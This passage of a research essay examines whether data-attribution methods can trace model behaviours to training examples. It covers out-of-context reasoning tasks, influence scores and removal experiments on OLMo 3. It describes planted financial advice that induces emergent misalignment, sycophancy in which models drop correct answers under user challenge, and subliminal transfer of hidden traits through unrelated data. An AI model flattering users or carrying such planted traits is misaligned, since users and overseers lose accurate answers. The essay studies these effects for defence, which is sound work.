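In a second task, each training example showed one flip of one of four named coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The favoured side came up 70% of the time in the data for half the models and 80% of the time for the other half. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that even a perfect observer needs at least 122 flips to tell a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% reliability, so a handful of examples would not be enough to tell them apart reliably.

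The 24 GPT-3.5 models could usually identify which side a coin favoured, but not whether it was biased. The eight GPT-4 models could do both. When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8 as a coin's bias, every model preferred 0.8, although those trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The models also overestimated the biases. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they all put the chance of heads above 90%.

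The functions task used 19 simple functions with random six-letter names. A typical example gave the output for one input. Without seeing a definition, the models could often write one as Python code, and could also work backwards from output to input. This worked even for x + 883, which is unlikely to have appeared often in pretraining. However, the models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never x + 5, for which they often wrote x + 2 or x + 3.

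These tasks all attach the hidden fact to a name, so an investigator could find the relevant examples by searching for that name. In another version, each example showed three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions. The models identified the pair of functions more often than the baseline, though poorly. A fifth task, working out hidden zeros and ones from whether their sums were odd or even, also worked on Llama 3. Its weights are public, so an investigator could compute gradients for it.

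### What each distance contributes

Suppose the distances were exact and a perfect reasoner knew where the known cities are. One distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. A reasoner with only three distances needs all of them to locate the city, but one with thousands could lose almost all of them and still conclude that the city is Paris.

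Noise turns each circle into a band about 400 km wide, so which distances help identify Paris depends on the alternative city. New York is 5,837 km from Paris, 5,570 km from London and 5,768 km from Madrid. Ignoring rounding, a noisy distance between Paris and New York is long enough to rule out London about two-thirds of the time, but Madrid only about one time in six. Moscow is 2,486 km from Paris, 2,501 km from London and 3,441 km from Madrid, so its distance always rules out Madrid but hardly ever rules out London.

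An explanation of why the model output "Paris" therefore needs to specify the alternative answer. The New York examples help explain why it output Paris rather than London, and the Moscow examples help explain why it output Paris rather than Madrid. A target function that uses only the log-probability of "Paris" mixes these contrasts in proportions that depend on which other cities the model assigns high probability.

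### What each coin flip contributes

A coin makes the contributions easier to calculate. Suppose the reasoner must decide whether the chance of heads is 0.7 or 0.3. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the log-odds in favour of 0.7 are

$$\log\frac{P(0.7 \mid \text{flips})}{P(0.3 \mid \text{flips})} = \log\frac{P(0.7)}{P(0.3)} + h\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} + t\log\frac{0.3}{0.7}.$$

Each head adds 0.85 and each tail subtracts 0.85. If the reasoner has no initial preference, the first term is zero, and 70 heads in 100 flips give a total of about 34.

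On this scale, each flip makes an exact contribution that does not depend on the other flips. In the final probability, that contribution is too small to notice. With all 100 flips, the reasoner gives the wrong answer a probability of about 2 in a million billion, and removing one head raises it only to between 4 and 5 in a million billion. The reasoner changes its conclusion only after 41 of the 70 heads are removed.

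The contributions also depend on the alternative, and can even change sign. The table uses the same 100 flips throughout.

| 0.7 compared with | Each head adds | Each tail adds | Total log-odds for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.85 | −0.85 | 33.9 |
| 0.5 | +0.34 | −0.51 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.13 | +0.41 | 2.8 |

The heads explain why the reasoner chose 0.7 over 0.3, but every head favours 0.8 over 0.7, so only the tails explain why it chose 0.7 over 0.8. A list of "the examples responsible for 0.7" without a stated alternative would therefore be right for one comparison and backwards for the other.

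A language model may weigh the flips differently from the ideal reasoner, which compares 0.7 with 0.3 and gives a head and a tail equal weight. If the model learns only the frequency of heads, its log-odds for heads are log(70/30), or 0.847. Removing a head lowers this by 0.014, while removing a tail raises it by 0.034, more than twice as much.

### What pretraining supplies

The first term in the coin formula is what the reasoner believed before seeing any flips. A starting preference of 1,000 to 1 for a fair coin would subtract 6.9 from the 8.2 in the table, leaving the reasoner only 79% sure that the coin's bias is 0.7. Pretraining gives a language model similar starting preferences, and the preference for Istanbul over Ankara was strong enough to outweigh the evidence from the distances. An investigator could therefore search all the fine-tuning examples without finding the source of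 that mistake.

The model also needs knowledge from pretraining to identify a city from distances. The fine-tuning data didn't include where Santiago is or what people eat in Paris. One reader, commenting on a post about *Connecting the Dots* on the forum LessWrong, argued that this made the results unsurprising, because fine-tuning only has to make the new name trigger a concept the model can already represent. The reader doubted that this should be called reasoning.

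Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for much the same account. They trained low-rank adapters on Gemma 3 12B, using the city and function tasks among others. The vectors an adapter added to the model's activations almost always lay along a single line, both on a training example and on an unrelated passage. The adapter had in effect learned one steering vector, and training such a vector directly worked about as well or better. Wang and colleagues propose that the vector moves the model towards a representation it already had, which other parts of the model then use to answer questions about food or countries.

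The account has gaps. On the city and function tasks, models trained with adapters in every layer learned the training data but almost none of the wider knowledge, which appeared only when the adapters were confined to a single layer. The vector also differed greatly between training runs and had little in common with the obvious guess, the activations for the real city's name minus those for its code. A probe built from that guess could therefore use the wrong direction.

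Attribution also depends on when the model combines the evidence. According to Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, this could happen during training or while the model computes its answer. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained only the representations of new words on logical rules and concluded that the core of the reasoning happens during training. If so, each distance slightly strengthens the link between the code and Paris on its own, and adding up influence scores might work fairly well. If the model instead stored the distances separately and combined them when asked, a distance would matter only alongside others, and the summed scores could be badly wrong.

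A model can also draw a conclusion that its training examples do not support. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and argued that correct and false inferences come from the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not the concepts are related. An investigator who looks only for examples that logically support a false conclusion may therefore find none, even though a group of examples produced it.

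### Descriptions and demonstrations

The scattered evidence can also combine descriptions of a behaviour with examples of it. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, always replies in German. The training data described the chatbots' habits but contained no examples of them. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. This is abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation.

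The result did not extend to the other two chatbots or to the smaller GPT-4o mini. After seeing replies made mostly of words that begin with vowels, GPT-4o became less likely to name Axolotl, the chatbot that replies this way.

In a second experiment, the training data included both the descriptions and the demonstrations. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. A model that had first learned the descriptions reached a 50% share of such words after four rounds, while a model without them needed all seven. The descriptions and demonstrations may therefore have acted together, though they share almost no wording and clustering by similarity would probably separate them. But the comparison model had no earlier fine-tuning. The descriptions had also made the first model's replies shorter, and the researchers do not know how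 this affected the results. A comparison model trained on descriptions of unrelated chatbots would show whether the content of the descriptions mattered.

### What a correct answer would contain

An explanation of this kind of conclusion should give a set of examples and the inference they support. The highest-scoring example isn't enough, because the model would have reached the same conclusion without it. For City 50337, the explanation might be that about 2,500 noisy distances and as many compass directions fit Paris better than any other large city, given what the model learned in pretraining about where the known cities are. If someone asks about London, the explanation should identify the distances that fit Paris better than London.

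The usual removal test can check whether the documents as a set are responsible for the answer. To test whether the model inferred the answer from the distances, the investigator can shuffle them among the known cities while keeping the same codes, cities and numbers. If the model still answers "Paris", it did not get that answer from the distances agreeing on one location.

The set of responsible examples may be large. Each coded city accounts for a fifth of the 25,225 training examples, which conflicts with the usual assumption, described by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, that the responsible set is small. Some attribution work already traces behaviour to large sets. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) divided the pretraining corpus Dolma 3 into bins and added up the influence scores in each to find where a model's social reasoning came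 from. They checked selected regions by making the model unlearn them and comparing the result with unlearning random text on the same topics. This method identifies a set of examples but doesn't show what the model inferred from them.

### Indirect evidence from mathematical reasoning

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines whether real models draw weakly on many documents when they reason. The researchers used EK-FAC to score how much each of five million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations, and the models wrote out their steps. Because the answers differed in length and predictability,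 the researchers divided each score by the answer's negative log-probability.

Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. For 30–55% of the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included one with the answer. For the reasoning questions, the share was only 7.4% with the smaller model and zero with the larger. The answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the five million documents, but in documents that ranked lower.

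The influential documents for reasoning more often showed how to solve a problem of the same type. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included one that calculated a slope in code or mathematics. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, whereas answers to factual questions mostly had separate sources. Layout explained some of this overlap. In Ruis and colleagues' examples, the scores for two questions with the same method and layout had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.55 for a pair with different layouts and 0.2 for a pair in which one question looked similar but needed no reasoning.

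In the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, which is unexpected if reasoning simply draws on more documents. Ruis and colleagues think noise may be responsible. They also scored only a sample of the pretraining data, which could have missed rare but highly influential documents, though they consider this unlikely. The two models' scores for the same questions had an average correlation of only 0.02, so the documents one model relied on are a poor guide to those the other relied on. To check the scores, Ruis and colleagues removed highly ranked fine-tuning examples and retrained a seven-billion-parameter model, without repeating pretraining. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed examples at random.

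Even if the main finding is right, it concerns a different kind of reasoning. A single page can contain the whole rule for calculating a slope, but the location of City 50337 has to be worked out from several distances. The models also wrote out their working in the answer, so they could use earlier steps in later ones. Ruis and colleagues leave inductive reasoning to future work.

### An experiment with a known answer

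No published study appears to have tested whether attribution methods can trace an inductive conclusion when the correct answer is known. Imran and colleagues list influence functions among the tools that future work could apply to their task. In the factual test by Jiao and colleagues, each planted example states the false fact on its own. The closest study is *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), which tested methods for finding the informative example within a prompt. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, the methods assigned widely different shares of the credit to the written steps, with one assigning over 80%.

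The function max(n, −2), one of those used by Treutlein and colleagues, would suit such a test. It returns its input, or −2 if the input is lower than that. The training inputs run from −99 to 98. Two alternative definitions, "always return the input" and "always return −2", each fit part of this range. The 97 inputs below −2 rule out only the first alternative, the 100 inputs above −2 rule out only the second, and the input −2 fits all three definitions. An ideal reasoner would respond to the removal of training examples as follows.

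| Inputs removed from training | Can it rule out "return the input"? | Can it rule out "return −2"? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| All 97 below −2 | No | Yes |
| All 100 above −2 | Yes | No |
| A random 97 | Yes | Yes |

The experimenter would fine-tune an open model on these examples, together with other functions, and first confirm that it can state the definition. They would then score every example twice. The first target would be the log-probability of the correct definition minus that of one alternative, and the second would use the other alternative. A good method should rank the inputs below −2 highest for the first target and those above −2 highest for the second. Keyword search is a useful comparison because it would succeed on the first target but fail on the second. Every output for an input below −2 is "−2", which also appears in the definition, so a search would find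 those examples by matching text.

Retraining without each group would show whether the model had used the examples as an ideal reasoner would. An ideal reasoner needs only one input below −2 to rule out "return the input", but a language model probably needs more. Runs that keep 1, 3, 10 or 30 of the 97 would show roughly how many it needs, and whether the scores predicted that number. Ten runs of each of these four conditions and the four in the table would take 80 fine-tunes. An adapter in a single layer, like those that worked on Gemma, would keep the runs short.

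The same runs would show part of what pretraining contributes. Without the inputs below −2, the data fits two definitions equally well, so which one the model learns depends on biases it already had. Tracing those biases to documents would require pretraining models with and without texts that explain the max function. Only small models are cheap enough to pretrain this way, and they may not be able to make the inference at all.

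## What it means when removing the top-ranked examples changes nothing

An attribution method ranks the training data even when no small set of examples is responsible. If an investigator removes the top-ranked examples, retrains and still sees the behaviour, the ranking may be wrong, the measurement may be faulty, or there may be no such set. Rosser and Lee found that removal had little effect on six of the seven behaviours they studied in OLMo 3, although the same kind of removal had cut harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by more than half.

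### Seven habits of OLMo 3

They trained a low-rank adapter on the seven-billion-parameter mid-trained model, using about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official SFT data with the same mix of categories. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training: using bold type and similar formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They measured each behaviour with 100 questions and an LLM judge.

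They ranked the examples in four ways. EK-FAC supplied gradient scores, and a second LLM judge read every example. A probe, fitted to model-written answers that strongly showed or strongly avoided the behaviour, scored each example's activations. The fourth method measured how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on each example and compared this with the change on prompts that bring out the behaviour. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the adapter and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

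Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples reduced only refusal clearly more than random removal did, and removing 25% had little further effect on the other behaviours. The result for validating feelings is especially surprising because this habit has a recognisable wording. Only about 50 examples (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and 1.2% contain "feeling". Yet removing 2,500 examples did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid.

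The model retrained without the probe's top-ranked examples for references to ethical frameworks scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours too, so this run had failed to produce an assistant. The result therefore didn't show that the probe had found the source of those references, as it first seemed to. For presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed examples in stages, following the LLM judge's ranking. The behaviour declined as the dataset shrank, but just as fast when they removed examples at random.

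Two further experiments did not depend on ranking individual examples. In the first, adapters trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still showed every behaviour except refusal, though bold type and validating feelings were weaker. In the second, deleting the bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

Refusal changed with the training data, as a traceable behaviour should. Training on coding problems alone did not make the model refuse more. Adding the examples that the judge or the probe ranked in the top 25% for refusal made it refuse more often than the model trained on the full sample without the top 10%.

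### The same methods on planted financial advice

To test whether the rankings could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed the 6,000 top-ranked examples, retrained the model, and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions.

| Ranking | Bad examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers |
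|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed 191 more bad examples than the activation method, yet left twice as much misalignment. If all the bad examples had contributed equally, EK-FAC should have done at least as well. The activation method may have removed the more harmful ones, which would fit the earlier evidence that some bad advice causes more misalignment than others. The gap could also be due to variation between training runs, because each figure appears to come from a single run. Sampling error on these eight questions, about one percentage point for each model, is too small to explain it. EK-FAC would have scored higher than the activation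 method on a test that only counted recovered examples.

The random control also reveals redundancy. It removed half of the bad examples but only a quarter of the misalignment.

This task is much easier than tracing OLMo 3's habits because half of the data was bad, and all the bad examples were of one recognisable kind. A method that succeeds here can find a large, distinctive source but may still miss 50 scattered examples among 25,000.

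### Five explanations and how to test them

A failed removal has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement is too noisy | Repeat the original run and the random removal with several seeds | Runs on identical data differ by as much as the expected effect |
| The ranking is wrong | Plant known examples, and compare training on the top-ranked examples with training on random ones | The method misses the planted examples, and its top-ranked examples have no extra effect |
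| The cause is redundant | Remove every example of the suspected kind | The behaviour ends only when nearly all of them are gone |
| The cause is spread over nearly all the data | Train on random samples of several sizes, and on each tenth of the ranking | Every tenth has a similar effect, which grows with the amount of data |
| The model learned the behaviour earlier | Train the same starting model on unrelated data from another source | The behaviour appears anyway |

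Noise can hide any effect of removal, so it makes sense to check for it first. With 100 independent answers per model, half of which show the behaviour, the difference between two models' rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Variation between training runs adds to this error and can be very large, as in Nautiyal's three runs. A report of a failed removal should therefore state the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Noise could have hidden modest effects in the OLMo 3 study, but it does not easily explain why six behaviours appeared after training on coding problems.

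The finance test makes it unlikely that all four rankings are useless, but they could still be wrong for particular habits. For example, the LLM judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and unquestioning compliance, so it might not rank an answer that comforts someone in distress near the top for validating feelings. A direct check would be to remove the roughly 300 examples that contain "feeling" and retrain. The experiment with bold type comes closer to this check because it changed the obvious examples without ranking them. The behaviour persisted.

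Redundancy is a natural explanation when many examples of one kind contribute to the behaviour. As in the threshold example, the investigator may have removed most of them and still left enough to produce it. Redundancy is less plausible for habits that appeared after training on coding problems alone, unless the coding answers can also produce those habits. In that case, the cause is spread across most of the data rather than limited to one distinct kind of example.

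### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank, Ying and colleagues studied one such widespread behaviour in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). When OLMo 3 answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they challenged the answer with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer in 12.5% of cases after SFT and 31.6% after DPO.

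The 260,000 preference pairs contain no obvious examples that would teach a model to give way to users. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact. In those 11, both responses comply with a reasonable request. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of accepted responses and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the labels did not favour agreement in general. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was accepted only 10.6% of the time.

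Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with the behaviour-change vector that had worked on harmful compliance in OLMo 2. Removing the top 60,000 had little effect. They also tried a method that scores a pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure favours the accepted response over the rejected one. With OLMo 3's training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs. The method did select effective pairs from an older preference dataset, so a faulty ranking is a less likely explanation.

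The source was a difference between the models that wrote the responses. In 125,000 of the pairs, the large Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted response and the small Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The large model gave way to challenges 13.6% of the time, the small one 0.6%. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on random samples of these pairs:

| Pairs used for DPO | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
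| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All 125,000 | 38.1% |
| All 125,000, with accepted and rejected responses swapped | 0.6% |

The steady rise suggests that each pair adds a little. The behaviour almost disappeared when the responses were swapped, which kept the prompts and texts but reversed the difference between the two writers. The swapped model was also worse in general, scoring 39.3% on the full set of questions instead of 57.7%, but the sycophancy test used only questions that every model in the study answered correctly.

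In 15 further experiments with other pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Fine-tuning on the accepted responses alone raised the model's rate only to 21.3%, so most of the effect depends on the contrast between accepted and rejected responses.

Blank and colleagues conclude from the samples that one could remove over 70% of the preference data without affecting sycophancy. This is true only if the remaining 75,000 pairs all come from the Qwen half. A random 75,000 of the full 260,000 pairs would include about 36,000 from that half. The records of which model wrote each response were also more useful than the rankings. Training only on the other main part of the data, where GPT-4.1 chose the responses from a pool of 23 models, gave a rate of 21.1% and removed more than half of the increase, but there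 was no control that removed an equally large random set of pairs.

### Behaviour that was already there

Rosser and Lee favour a different explanation for OLMo 3's habits. They suspect that the mid-trained model already had several assistant-like personas, and that training on almost any assistant data makes it adopt one, along with that persona's other habits. OLMo 3's mid-training had included the Tülu 3 data from which the developers adapted some of the SFT examples. Their test with cut-off responses also suggested that most of these habits were already present.

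If mid-training supplied the habits, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. The researchers tested this on two behaviours, training the model without mid-training four times as long so that it became a coherent assistant. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings at 10%. This supports the explanation, but validating feelings was one of the two habits that looked newly taught in SFT, so it is unclear why skipping mid-training would make it easier to filter out.

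Whether a behaviour counts as already learned can also depend on the measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 and two other model families for sycophancy at each training stage. The SFT models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. The table compares the paper's OLMo 3 results with those of Blank and colleagues.

| Form of sycophancy | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
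|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a simple challenge (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Drops it when the user names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Drops it after a series of stronger arguments (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or validates the user when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

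Only the first measure rose a lot during DPO. Under stronger pressure, the SFT model already gave way so often that preference training had less room to increase the rate. Agreement with opinions had its largest later rise during reinforcement learning. An investigator who saw only the second row and then searched the preference data would be looking for the cause of a change that did not happen.

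The search for earlier causes of emergent misalignment leads back to pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* first showed that models fine-tuned on harmless advice can already represent a misaligned persona. Strengthening one feature in such a Gemma 3 model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. When they fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature, 21 of the 23 features became more active.

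Only model-written answers based on these documents reliably caused misalignment, so more active features were not enough. In Gemma 3, such answers raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for model-written answers based on random documents, so the content had an effect beyond that of the format. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning links a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant's role. If so, removing fine-tuning examples could break the link without showing where the persona came from.

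The evidence for that origin is weak. The models' pretraining data is secret, so the researchers used documents from OLMo 3's corpus instead, and they call the connection correlational. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* provides some independent support for the general idea, reporting that the mix of pretraining data affects later misalignment.

### Traits in unrelated data

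Another possible explanation for the coding experiment, which Rosser and Lee also raise, is that the coding answers themselves might carry the habits, although nothing in them looks like political bias or sympathy. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output that has no apparent connection to the trait, as with the number sequences that passed on misalignment.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight kinds of training task besides numbers, though its strength varied. In summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost completely, while one for giraffes did not pass on at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and another model trained on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text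 was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. An LLM judge reading the data would probably have mistaken the contradicting texts for evidence against the trait.

Gradient scores do not depend on what a text appears to be about, so they might identify responsible examples that a reader would miss. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using number sequences that carried a preference for an animal. They ranked the sequences by EK-FAC and other gradient scores, divided each ranking into tenths and trained a separate model on each tenth. If the scores are right, the models' preference should weaken from the top tenth to the bottom. They repeated every run ten times, which largely rules out noise.

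A Qwen model's preference for dogs weakened almost steadily. The order was much less clear for its preference for elephants. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, ranking whole sequences made almost no difference, except on the preference for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why the method worked in some cases and failed in others.

Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole sequences. The Qwen model that learned from only the top 10% of tokens preferred dogs as strongly as one that learned from all of them, while matching that result with whole sequences took the top 30%. Earlier work had found that the trait depends mainly on a few tokens, at points where models with different preferences would have written different numbers. These tokens occur throughout the dataset. The cause can therefore be a few tokens in each of nearly all the examples, so an investigator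 may do better to leave the suspect tokens out of the loss than to remove whole examples.

To find out whether OLMo 3 learned a habit from coding data or already had it, the investigator can change who wrote the answers. If OLMo 3 shows the same habits after training on coding solutions written by people or by several unrelated models, it probably had them already. If the habits change with the writer, it learned them from the data, as it did with sycophancy. Subliminal learning in the strict sense is the less likely explanation for OLMo 3, because the evidence for it comes mostly from pairs of copies of the same model, and other companies' models wrote much of OLMo 3's SFT data. But the Qwen responses changed OLMo 3's sycophancy, so traits can pass between different models through preference pairs.

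### How far the OLMo 3 result generalises

Rosser and Lee did most of this work in a short research programme, so retraining time limited what they could try. They left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens and trained an adapter instead of the whole model. Their model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, against 98% for the official SFT model. Much of what it learned may therefore have been how to act as an assistant at all, which would favour the conclusion that SFT only brings out existing habits. Training on the full dataset, which is a hundred times as large, might teach some habits more directly and make them easier to filter, but it might also supply more substitutes for each example removed.

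The difficulty probably extends beyond small adapters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied traits of Gemini after SFT, also reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.
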